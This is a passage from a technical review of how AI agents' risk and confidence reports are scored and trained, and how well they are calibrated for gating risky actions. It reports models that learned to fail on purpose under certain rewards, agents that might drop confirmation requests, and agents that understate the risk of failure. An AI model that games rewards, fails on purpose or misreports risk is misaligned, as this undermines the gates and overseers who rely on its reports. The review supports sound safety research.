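The memory may not explain all of the improvement, because the models also reduced their exposure over time when the researchers hid the risk reports. Comparing the conditions late in the run is more informative. At that stage, the gap was smaller with true reports than with hidden ones for four of the five models. The difference was large for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.235 against 0.531) and small for GPT-5.5 (0.462 against 0.519). For Kimi K2.5, the gap was slightly larger with true reports.

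Closer agreement with the filter did not coincide with better returns. With true reports, Gemini had the smallest late gap and the worst return, a loss of 30.8%, while Kimi had the largest late gap and the best return, a loss of 12.5%. One year of trading in three assets is too little data to establish whether the gap and returns are related, but it shows that a good calibration score here is not evidence of good forecasts.

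The researchers also gave three models false reports of severe risk problems, and all three cut their exposure. GPT-5.5 and Claude then lost about nine percentage points more than with true reports, while Gemini did slightly better. Since even an untrue memory note can change an agent's behaviour, a developer has to protect the record as well as choose the formula.

### Regret computed from interaction logs

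Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose an index of "cognitive regret" that decides when an agent should act alone, when it should be more careful and when a person should take over. They describe regret as a comparison between the chosen action and a better alternative, but the index contains no such comparison. Its formula is

index = min(1, P × S / T).

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% (a factor of e^0.15) with each recent prompt the agent has sent the user. S measures the user's resistance as 0.5 times the response delay relative to normal, plus 0.3 times the refusal rate, plus 0.2 times the rate at which the user abandons tasks. T, the user's trust, starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by (1 − 0.05 × the index) after each action.

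For example, a resident in a care home takes 15 seconds to answer a prompt instead of the expected 5, refuses 20% of requests and abandons 10%, which makes S about 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is about 0.27, and the agent carries on as normal. After five, with trust at 0.6, it is about 0.56. At 0.6 the agent has to interrupt what it is doing or switch to a safe mode, and at a higher critical level it hands over to a person. (Almohammadi and colleagues also refer to trust recovering, but the printed formula can only lower it.)

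This formula includes neither a stated probability nor a record of whether harm occurred, so it can't be classed as proper or improper. The TeaParty formula at least counts wrong decisions. A migration with a 5% risk of data loss and one with a 41% risk get the same index if the user has been equally patient in both cases. If a developer trained an agent to keep the index low, the agent would also learn to send fewer prompts, including requests for confirmation before a dangerous step.

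In a simulation of 100 runs with 100 steps each, the full method had no "silent failures", while a baseline that relied on a sensor had them in 96% of runs. The full method first intervened after 4.1 steps on average, and the baseline after 72.0. The comparison covers cases in which the sensor had frozen, which disables a method that depends on it. The simulated friction between agent and user also feeds directly into the index. The result therefore shows that the gate reacts to its inputs, but does not establish that the index predicts harm. Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm rate is measured against the index's own threshold, because the simulation does not record which actions were actually safe.

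Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the gate to recorded runs from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Across 208 scenarios, the share of tasks refused or blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. For five other models, it changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They conclude that the gate strengthens models that are already safe and can't replace safety training.

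The test's design makes both findings hard to interpret. AgentHarm has no users whose delays could feed the index, so the test replaced response delay with a severity weight for the type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright. With the default settings and no refusals or abandoned tasks, the index reaches 0.6 at the second step of any cybercrime task and the seventh step of any copyright task. In effect, the gate stops a task after a number of steps set by a label for how harmful the task is. The published results don't include how often it would stop harmless tasks.

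The contrast between safe and unsafe models may come from the grading. For the two models that improved, the researchers checked which tools the agent called. For the other five, they searched chat replies for refusal phrases and counted a reply such as "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance.

### Verdicts

None of the six schemes makes the agent's exact probability the single best report, so none gets the verdict "honest". The table lists the ChowScore and the surprise rate separately because each has its own implied threshold.

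| Signal | What the agent supplies | What the signal compares it with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefGRPO bonus | "correct" or "wrong", after the query has run | whether the answer was right | only a threshold, at 50% risk |
| ChowScore | the same statement | whether the answer was right | only a threshold, at 90% risk |
| Prospective Hindsight weight | "success", "failure" or "uncertain" | the verifier's result | not a score of a prediction; it sets how much each attempt counts |
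| Surprise rate | the same prediction | the verifier's result | only a threshold, at 50% risk; unclear for "uncertain" |
| MISE calibration reward | good or bad labels for its own actions | share of the maximum game score | for yes-or-no tasks, deflates risks between 10% and 50% and inflates those between 50% and 90%; definition of the self-evaluation unclear |
| CAPO loss | the probabilities of the words in its answer | other answers to the same question | not a score of a prediction; it rewards ranking only |
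| Trading calibration score | proposed positions | positions that the risk layer allows | not a score of a prediction |
| Cognitive regret index | no report | no outcome | not a score of a prediction |

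## What training experiments show about the choice of formula

The expected-score test finds the report with the best average reward, but training may never lead a model to give that report. The Best-of-N experiment selected among answers that a model could already give. Other researchers have trained models on different formulas and measured what the models reported afterward. In most of these studies, the model answers a question and states its confidence, so the harm is a wrong answer, which a program can check immediately. Wrong answers are also far more common than data loss is in the migration example.

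### Adding the Brier score to a correctness reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* compares two rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. The model trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which depends on two of the supplied paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of these from each question, which made some questions much harder.

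| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't keep the reports near the model's belief. After this training, the Brier score was 0.37, the same as the share of wrong answers. A model that always reports zero risk gets that score. The researchers asked this model for a confidence only after training, but Tan and colleagues had a smaller model state its confidence throughout correctness-only training, with much the same result. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the smaller model got 58% of the answers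 wrong and reported an average risk of about 1%.

Adding the Brier score cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. A model could achieve most of that gain without any insight into individual questions. If a model with this accuracy reported a 38% risk for every question, it would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

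The separate classifier is a form of role separation in which one model answers and another, trained only to predict correctness, supplies the confidence. On HotpotQA, it did almost as well as the model trained on the combined reward. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, it ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67) with the same ECE of 0.10. It did slightly worse on unfamiliar datasets, and it needs a second large model.

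The combined reward came with a prompt that told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so the prompt might have caused the improvement. The researchers tested this by swapping the prompts. The model trained on the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis prompt, while the correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.34 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

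An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is better than the alternatives but still too high for a gate set at 5% or 10%. The confidences on those questions were also inconsistent with each other. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidences of the different answers. The total shouldn't exceed 1, because only one answer can be right. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 elsewhere.

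### Models that learned to fail

Tan and colleagues compared 13 rewards on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and four datasets, and repeated part of the work on two other small models. Some of the rewards give too little credit for correct answers, so in theory the model should score higher by failing predictably. The table gives results for a version of HotpotQA with both relevant sources removed from "hard" questions and one removed from "medium" questions.

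| Reward | Accuracy: easy | Medium | Hard | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.53 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.75 | 0.204 | 0.064 |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.119 | 0.041 |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.97 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0.000 | 0.005 |
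| Log only | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0.000 | 0.005 |

When trained with the Brier or log score alone as the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model got at most 0.03% of answers right on any of the four datasets. A larger Qwen model got at most about 1% right. Some of the models trained on such rewards gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The mixtures failed more selectively. In theory, giving up earns a higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 50% if the Brier penalty counts double, and below about 65% with the log score. Relative to correctness-only training, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The log mixture lowered accuracy even on the easy questions, most of which probably fell below its higher threshold.

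Choosing by calibration measures alone would have led to the wrong model. From the second row of the table downwards, the AUROC (where there is one), the Brier score and the ECE all improve as the model gets worse at the task, because a wrong answer given on purpose is easy to predict. A comparison of formulas therefore also needs to include task success on the hardest cases, since gains on easy questions can offset deliberate failures on hard ones in the average.

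The incentive didn't always have an effect. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the model could solve only 32% of the hardest third, well below the 50% threshold, yet doubling the Brier penalty didn't change its accuracy on them. On DeepMath, both mixtures drove accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy questions. Tan and colleagues leave open when such failure occurs. The 3-billion-parameter model failed deliberately on the two datasets where it could answer only about 42% of questions correctly overall, and hardly at all on the two where it could answer about two thirds. Perhaps a habit of giving up spreads from question to question, and develops only if it increases the reward on most of them.

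Tan and colleagues also give a quick check for this flaw. Suppose a proper reward gives f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The best expected reward changes with the chance of success at a rate of f(c) − g(c), and this difference never falls as c rises. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state, a better chance of success never lowers the best expected reward. The doubled Brier penalty fails this check because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

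The check also shows how to make the log score safe. The lowest possible confidence in these experiments was 1/202, so multiplying the log score by 0.19 (1/ln 202) makes a right answer at that confidence worth 0, slightly more than a wrong one. Accuracy was 41.9% with this weight, compared with 42.0% with a reward for correctness only.

A reward can pass the check and still perform poorly. The "Brier-log hybrid" reward passes, but the 3-billion-parameter model trained with it reached only 26% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 42% for correctness only and 41% for correctness and Brier. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little reward for effort on difficult questions. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and reports that chance honestly, its average reward is 0.40 under correctness only, 0.16 under correctness and Brier, and 0.09 under the hybrid.

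### Which way the remaining error leans

Strictly proper rewards share the same best report, but they differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards from those that penalize understated risk least to those that penalize it most, and predicted that the trained models' errors would follow this order. The first two columns of numbers below give the expected extra penalty for an agent that believes the risk is 50% and reports 30% or 70%. The other columns give the average reported risk minus the actual failure rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means understated risk.

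| Reward | Penalty for 30% | Penalty for 70% | BigMath, 3B model | Modified HotpotQA, 3B model | Modified HotpotQA, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | −32 | −55 | −38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | −18 | −23 | −33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | −4 | −1 | −21 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | −2 | −6 | −15 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
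| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 | −1 | −5 | −18 |

As predicted, models generally understated risk much more under the rewards at the top of the table than under those at the bottom. However, the last four rewards do not follow the predicted order. The hybrid should push reports up the most, but the 4-billion-parameter model understated risk by more with the hybrid than with the plain Brier reward.

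The incentive to err on the cheaper side explains only a small part of this trend. If reports scatter around their centre with a standard deviation σ, and the reward has weight function w, the best centre lies approximately

−σ² × w′(p)/w(p)

away from the belief p. For a belief of 50% and a scatter of 10 percentage points, that is 2 points upwards under the hybrid and 2 points downwards under Overconfidence-1000. The observed differences between those two rewards are between 15 and 18 points.

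The strength of the penalty probably matters more than its direction. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes understating a 50% risk by 20 points by only 0.005, an eighth of the penalty under the Brier reward. All the models began by understating risk heavily (by 70 points on BigMath for the 3-billion-parameter model), and a weak penalty does little to correct this. A designer who wants reports to err on the cautious side should therefore check the size of the penalty near the risks that matter, rather than rely on the formula's asymmetry.

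A small average error can also hide large errors that cancel out. On BigMath, the model trained on correctness and Brier understated risk by only 2 points overall. Splitting the questions by difficulty gives a different picture:

| Questions | Actual failure rate | Average reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 14% |
| Medium | 25% | 28% |
| Hard | 69% | 50% |

The reports are too close to the middle. This can happen even when the model is honest, because a model that can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones should give reports that vary less than the true failure rates. For someone setting a gate, the effect is still the same as understated risk on the most dangerous cases. An evaluator can detect the problem only by grouping cases by something other than the report.

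### Predicting the end of an episode

An agent's actions often help or do harm many steps later. When Hathidara trained the live ALFWorld agent to predict at every step the result of the whole attempt, its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

Nearly all of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. The untrained agent stated an average confidence of 48%, and the trained agents stated between 8% and 16%. Always stating the actual success rate as its confidence would have given an agent an ECE close to zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores fell in that range.

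The first three steps give better evidence of insight. About 20% of these steps belonged to successful attempts, and a constant report would have had a Brier score of roughly 0.15 to 0.16. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. Their AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while training that rewarded only the correct format raised it to 0.71. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Task success stayed at about 20%, so the agents didn't learn to fail on purpose.

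The agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66. Training in a second environment, TextWorld, improved this AUROC at the start of an attempt, though Hathidara couldn't establish whether the calibration reward was responsible. In the migration example, an agent like the ALFWorld one might learn that a certain database is dangerous to change, but not that the script it has just written is worse than its other attempts. A gate on individual actions needs information about the particular script.

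One detail of the rewards allows a direct test of the expected-score theory. To stop confidences from collapsing to 0 or 1, two of the four versions add a small bonus, 0.4c(1 − c), which is largest at a confidence of 50%. The bonus depends on the report, so it shifts the best one. For a chance of success s, the expected reward is highest at

c = (s + 0.2)/1.4.

With s = 0.05, the best confidence to state is 18%, and the agents trained with this bonus stated 16% on average. In the other two versions, the bonus grows with the distance from the group's average confidence. In theory this leaves the average unchanged, and those agents stated 8% to 9%. A term that looks like a harmless safeguard therefore moved the reports about as far as the algebra predicts.

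A second detail goes against the theory, because reweighting the attempts did not inflate the stated confidence. Two of the versions reweight each group of attempts so that successes and failures count equally in total. If one attempt in six succeeds, that success counts five times as much as each failure, which should raise the stated confidence. Average confidence was 16.3% with the reweighting and 16.1% without it under the first kind of bonus, and 8.2% with it and 8.5% without it under the second. Each version had only one training run, so neither result is firm.

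### What a ranking measure can't detect

Hathidara also compared six formulas on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop, and found little difference between them:

| Calibration reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spherical score (strictly proper) | 0.882 |
| Brier score (strictly proper) | 0.864 |
| Ranking reward | 0.845 |
| Absolute gap (improper) | 0.839 |
| Log score (strictly proper) | 0.828 |
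| Reward for a decision to trust the attempt or not | 0.820 |
| Task reward only | 0.559 |
| No training | 0.502 |

The six uncertainty intervals overlap, and repeating the Brier run with a different random seed gave 0.823. Hathidara concludes that having a calibration reward matters more than its form. That holds for ranking, but AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so the absolute-gap reward could have produced badly distorted reports and still scored 0.839.

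It could even have produced the all-or-nothing reports that theory predicts. If an agent states only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of the share of successes to which it gave 1 and the share of failures to which it gave 0. An agent that got 84% of each right would have an AUROC of 0.84. The ECE, the Brier score or a histogram of the reports would show whether this happened, but Hathidara gives none of these for the absolute-gap agent. The result is therefore no evidence that an improper formula is safe for a system that uses the reported number itself.

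In the appendix, an agent trained on the ranking reward learned to rank its attempts somewhat, but its confidences were badly calibrated. When it stated a confidence, it stated at least 80% in 39% of cases. Those high confidences averaged 86%, but only 33% of the attempts succeeded, so the agent reported an average risk of 14% where the failure rate was 67%. Attempts given a confidence between 20% and 80% succeeded even less often, at 20%, so the ranking still carried some information. Such reports could help a person decide which attempts to check first, but if a gate passed every attempt with a reported risk of up to 20%, two thirds of those attempts would fail.

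### When the training algorithm undoes a proper reward

A strictly proper formula can still produce dishonest reports if the training algorithm changes the reward before using it. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards so that the learning signal has a similar size for every group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that involve chance. Tan and colleagues therefore left the division out of their training.

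The effect is easiest to follow when all the reports in a group refer to the same event. Suppose the model writes eight risk reports for one migration, all close to r, and the migration then runs once. Under the Brier score, the reward's slope tells us how strongly training pushes the reports:

- If data is lost, the slope is 2(1 − r), which pushes the reports up.
- If no data is lost, the slope is −2r, which pushes them down.

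When p = 0.05 and reports are near 0.05, the upward push of 1.9 occurs 5% of the time and the downward push of 0.1 occurs 95% of the time, so the two balance on average, as they should for an honest report.

Now include the division. If the reports have a small standard deviation σ, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − r)σ after a loss and 2rσ after a clean run. Dividing by these numbers leaves a push of 1/σ upwards after a loss and 1/σ downwards after a clean run. The average push is

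(2p − 1)/σ,

which is negative for every risk below one half. This is the absolute gap again. The developer has written a Brier score, the training program acts on something else, and the migration agent's reports fall towards zero. Changing to another smooth proper score doesn't help, because its weight function appears in both the slope and the standard deviation and cancels out.

The problem remains when each attempt in the group has its own outcome, as in most of the studies above. With a 5% risk and eight attempts, 66% of groups contain no failure, and this share rises as the harm gets rarer. In those groups the rewards differ only because the reports differ slightly. If the reports are near 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the Brier rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.002, compared with about 0.30 in a group with one failure. Dividing by the group's standard deviation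 therefore amplifies reward differences in groups without a failure roughly 150 times as much as those in groups with one, and the groups without a failure all push the reported risk down.

An auditor should therefore apply the expected-score test to the signal that finally reaches the model. Leaving out the division solves this problem, and Hathidara's formula for training the live agents does this by only subtracting the group average.

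The training algorithm can also affect ranking more than the formula does. With the same ranking reward and spread bonus on WebShop, Hathidara's GRPO runs reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68. The RLOO runs, which compare each attempt with the average of the others in its group, reached 0.80 and 0.88. That difference is about three times the range among all six formulas. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause or measure calibration.

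### Reports that a model never makes

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reports that the model produces. If the migration agent only writes multiples of 10% from 10% to 90%, even a perfect scoring rule can at best move it to 10%, twice its belief of 5%. If it writes 5% once in a hundred times, that report appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and training can reinforce it only in those groups.

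PPO, another common algorithm, failed completely in Hathidara's comparison for a related reason. It relies on a second component that learns to predict rewards, and this component started untrained. The early updates were large and noisy and drove the agent's confidence output to a constant. From then on, all the reports in a group earned the same reward, so the data didn't favour any of them. The AUROC stayed at 0.5 in all three runs.

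A model that initially reports the same confidence on every task can still improve if its sampling varies. Hathidara's untrained ALFWorld agent reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in a test when it always chose its most likely output. Random sampling during training produced other values too, and the AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

Even when the honest report appears during training, an agent learns it slowly if the harm is rare. Suppose an agent believes the risk is 5% and must learn whether to report 5% or 10%. Under the Brier score, the honest report is better by 0.0025 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.022 across runs. It takes about 300 migrations for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. The log score increases both the difference and the noise, and it takes about 380 migrations.

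None of these experiments trained a model on a harm as rare as that. The nearest case is the ALFWorld agent, where the rare event was success, which occurred at about 5% of steps. Even without the bonus that favours 50%, the agent estimated the chance of success at 8% to 9%.

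## How well calibrated language models' risk predictions are

Most developers who ask an agent for a risk report use a model that was not trained on a calibration reward. The quality of its reports depends on what it has to predict. Language models usually understate the risk that their own work will fail, often by tens of percentage points. The newest models do much better at forecasting public events. There is almost no direct evidence on how well models estimate the probability that an action will do harm, which is what the migration agent has to report.

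### Predicting whether their own work will succeed

The clearest figures come from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success either before the attempt, with read-only access to the code, or afterwards, with access to the finished patch. In a third version, the reviewing agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table restates the results as the risk of failure.

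| Model and actual failure rate | Estimate made | Average reported risk | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 65% | before | 30% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| | after | 27% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| | after a bug hunt | 39% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 78% | before | 1% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | after | 23% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| | after a bug hunt | 38% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
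| Claude Opus 4.5, 73% | before | 36% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| | after | 39% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| | after a bug hunt | 53% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Every average estimate understates the risk. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the risk at 30% or less, so a gate set at 30% would have let those attempts through. Always reporting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than every score in the table. Always reporting each model's actual failure rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

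The estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks the differences are not significant (the 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75), but the earlier estimates did better for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, an agent put the risk at 55% beforehand because it couldn't look up the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and put the risk at 18%, but the patch failed.

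The bug hunt improved calibration, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it raised the reported risk almost equally on failed attempts (12 percentage points) and successful ones (11). Platt scaling, which converts the reports using a curve fitted to known outcomes, reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01 without a bug hunt. For the other two models, the bug hunt raised the reported risk more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that it helped distinguish failures from successes, but neither difference is significant.

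Using a different model as the reviewer does not reliably prevent underestimates of risk either. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was more lenient towards its own patches than towards Gemini's, but Gemini was also more lenient towards GPT's patches, giving them an average risk of only 9%. Both models understated the risk for both sets of patches. Even with role separation, then, a critic with no stake in the decision can still be far too optimistic.

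Estimates made partway through a task follow no consistent pattern. Kaddour and colleagues also had agents judge attempts that were 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average reported risk rose from 42% to 63% to 83%, above the actual failure rate of 73%. Its calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.31 to 0.21, but it became worse at distinguishing failures from successes. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because its reported risk rose faster on attempts that succeeded than on attempts that failed.

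Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in earlier Claude models. They asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set. All the Claude Sonnet models reported less risk as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less optimistic. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge it.

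Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models correct their reports after experiencing failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, choosing tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, like the memory notes described at the start. By the ninth contract, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time. Some models changed their decisions much more than their reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 changed almost nothing and roughly broke even.

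All the models in that experiment made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, allowing for some aversion to risk. But a developer can't count on an agent's decisions matching its stated probabilities. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about matters that nobody could know. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points, while their decisions moved by 48. If the agent itself decides whether to go ahead, an audit of its stated probabilities would miss that failure. A gate that acts on the reported probability at least keeps the decision consistent with the report.

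The AUROC figures need care when the models differ in ability, because a model that is better at a task also has better information for judging its answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use a measure from psychology that allows for this. It is the ability an ideal observer would need at the task to produce the model's confidence ratings, divided by the model's actual ability. A ratio of 1 means the ratings used all the information that went into the answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each made two-way judgements about short texts, with at least 10,000 trials per task. All the ratios were above 0.5 and clearly below 1, so the confidence ratings left out some of the information behind the answers. For an agent, this would be a gap between its report and the belief that its information supports.

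### Ways of obtaining the number

A developer can get a probability from a model by asking it to state one, calculating one from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or combining several sampled outputs. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on individual actions. Before each action, a critic model estimated the probability that the action would advance the task. The table shows ECE, with AUROC in brackets, for GPT-5.4 as the critic.

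| Method | Recorded web tasks | Live web tasks | Phone apps | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.53 (0.48) | 0.22 (0.76) | 0.34 (0.59) |
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.46 (0.60) | 0.41 (0.61) | 0.20 (0.77) | 0.34 (0.52) |
| Probability of answering "True" when asked if the action is right | 0.40 (0.62) | 0.42 (0.61) | 0.23 (0.69) | 0.40 (0.57) |
| Probabilities of the words in the action | 0.71 (0.34) | 0.44 (0.37) | 0.23 (0.68) | 0.56 (0.60) |
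| Probabilities combined over several samples | 0.21 (0.59) | 0.30 (0.48) | 0.69 (0.40) | 0.44 (0.45) |
| Stated number, with similar past cases in the prompt | 0.18 (0.70) | 0.17 (0.76) | 0.18 (0.78) | 0.25 (0.64) |

None of the first five methods is best on every benchmark. The shell commands are the closest to a migration. The plain stated number does about as well there as anything else, but its Brier score is 0.34, again worse than saying 50% every time. Word probabilities do badly on three of the four benchmarks. They measure how predictable a command's wording is, and a conventional command can still fail because a file is missing.

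The sampling method has the lowest ECE of the five methods on recorded web tasks and by far the highest on phone apps. Its Brier score is almost identical to its ECE on the last three benchmarks, as happens when a method gives nearly every action a confidence near the same end of the scale. It probably did well where that confidence happened to be close to the true rate. Its AUROC never rises above 0.59, so a developer who tested it only on the first benchmark would have picked it for the wrong reason.

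The last row shows the method Zeng and colleagues propose. After each finished task, a model labels every action as productive or unproductive, and the system stores the label beside the critic's original confidence. For each new action, the critic's prompt includes a balanced set of similar past actions, some productive and some not. The contract experiment also gave feedback through the prompt, but it used the model's last few results. Zeng and colleagues' method had the best or joint best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of benchmark and critic. With GPT-5.4 on shell commands, though, the Brier score only improved to 0.30.

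Task difficulty can affect calibration more than the choice between using a model's stated numbers and using its word probabilities. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested agents on eight benchmarks, including SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard questions from many fields).

| ECE | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
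| Stated number | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Word probabilities, last step | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Learned calibrator | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Temperature scaling makes all confidences less extreme by the same rule, so it barely changes their ranking. The learned calibrator is a simple statistical model trained on the results of past attempts, using 48 features of each attempt, such as how the word probabilities changed from step to step. On HLE, its AUROC was 0.64, barely above the 0.61 for the agent's stated confidence, so most of the drop in ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 probably came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

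Other researchers estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. *MICE for CATs* (2025) decodes a provisional output from each layer of a Llama 3 model and measures how similar it is to the final tool call. A classifier then turns the similarities into a confidence score. These scores matched or beat those from other methods on a smoothed version of ECE, and using them to decide whether to make a call led to better decisions. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) also used internal activity, from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict agents' success on shell, database and Python tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the text the agents produced.

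These results suggest that a model's stated risk estimate omits information that a developer could recover. But a classifier trained on outcomes is a separate predictor, so its accuracy doesn't make the agent's own report more honest. Training it also requires enough recorded outcomes, which a developer lacks when the harm is rare.

### Tools and post-training

An agent that gathers evidence before it reports may become more certain without becoming more accurate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three states: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning to use it. The comparison included only questions that the model got wrong in all three states, so the right risk report in hindsight was always 100%.

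| Average reported risk on wrong answers | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web search) | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| HotpotQA (web search) | 14% | 9% | 3% |
| AIME 2024 (running code) | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH-500 (running code) | 3% | 9% | 11% |

Web search made the model surer of its wrong answers, and running code made it less sure. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that search returns noisy material that looks like support, while code gives a definite result that can contradict the model. In a migration, reading documentation would be like searching the web, and a trial run on a copy would be like running code. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, since the search questions were all factual and the code questions all mathematical. Even the highest risk in the table, 14%, is very low for answers that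 were all wrong.

The last column also shows an effect of post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent. After this reinforcement learning, which didn't reward calibration, the reported risk on wrong search answers fell by about half or more. The correctness-only training described earlier had a similar effect.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), an older study, found that post-training distorts word probabilities in particular. It asked models multiple-choice questions about people described in survey data, where the description doesn't settle the answer. The probabilities that the models gave to the answers ranked people well but were badly miscalibrated. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, pushed these probabilities towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the outcome was. When asked to state a number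 instead, the same tuned models were considerably better calibrated but ranked people slightly worse. A developer using a tuned model therefore had a reason to prefer the stated number, though Zhang and colleagues' results for newer agents show little difference between the two.

### Predicting harm

To measure how well agents predict harm, a researcher would have an agent state the probability of a specific harm, let it act, record whether the harm occurred, and repeat this many times. Such studies are hard to find, and the closest ones each omit at least one of these steps.

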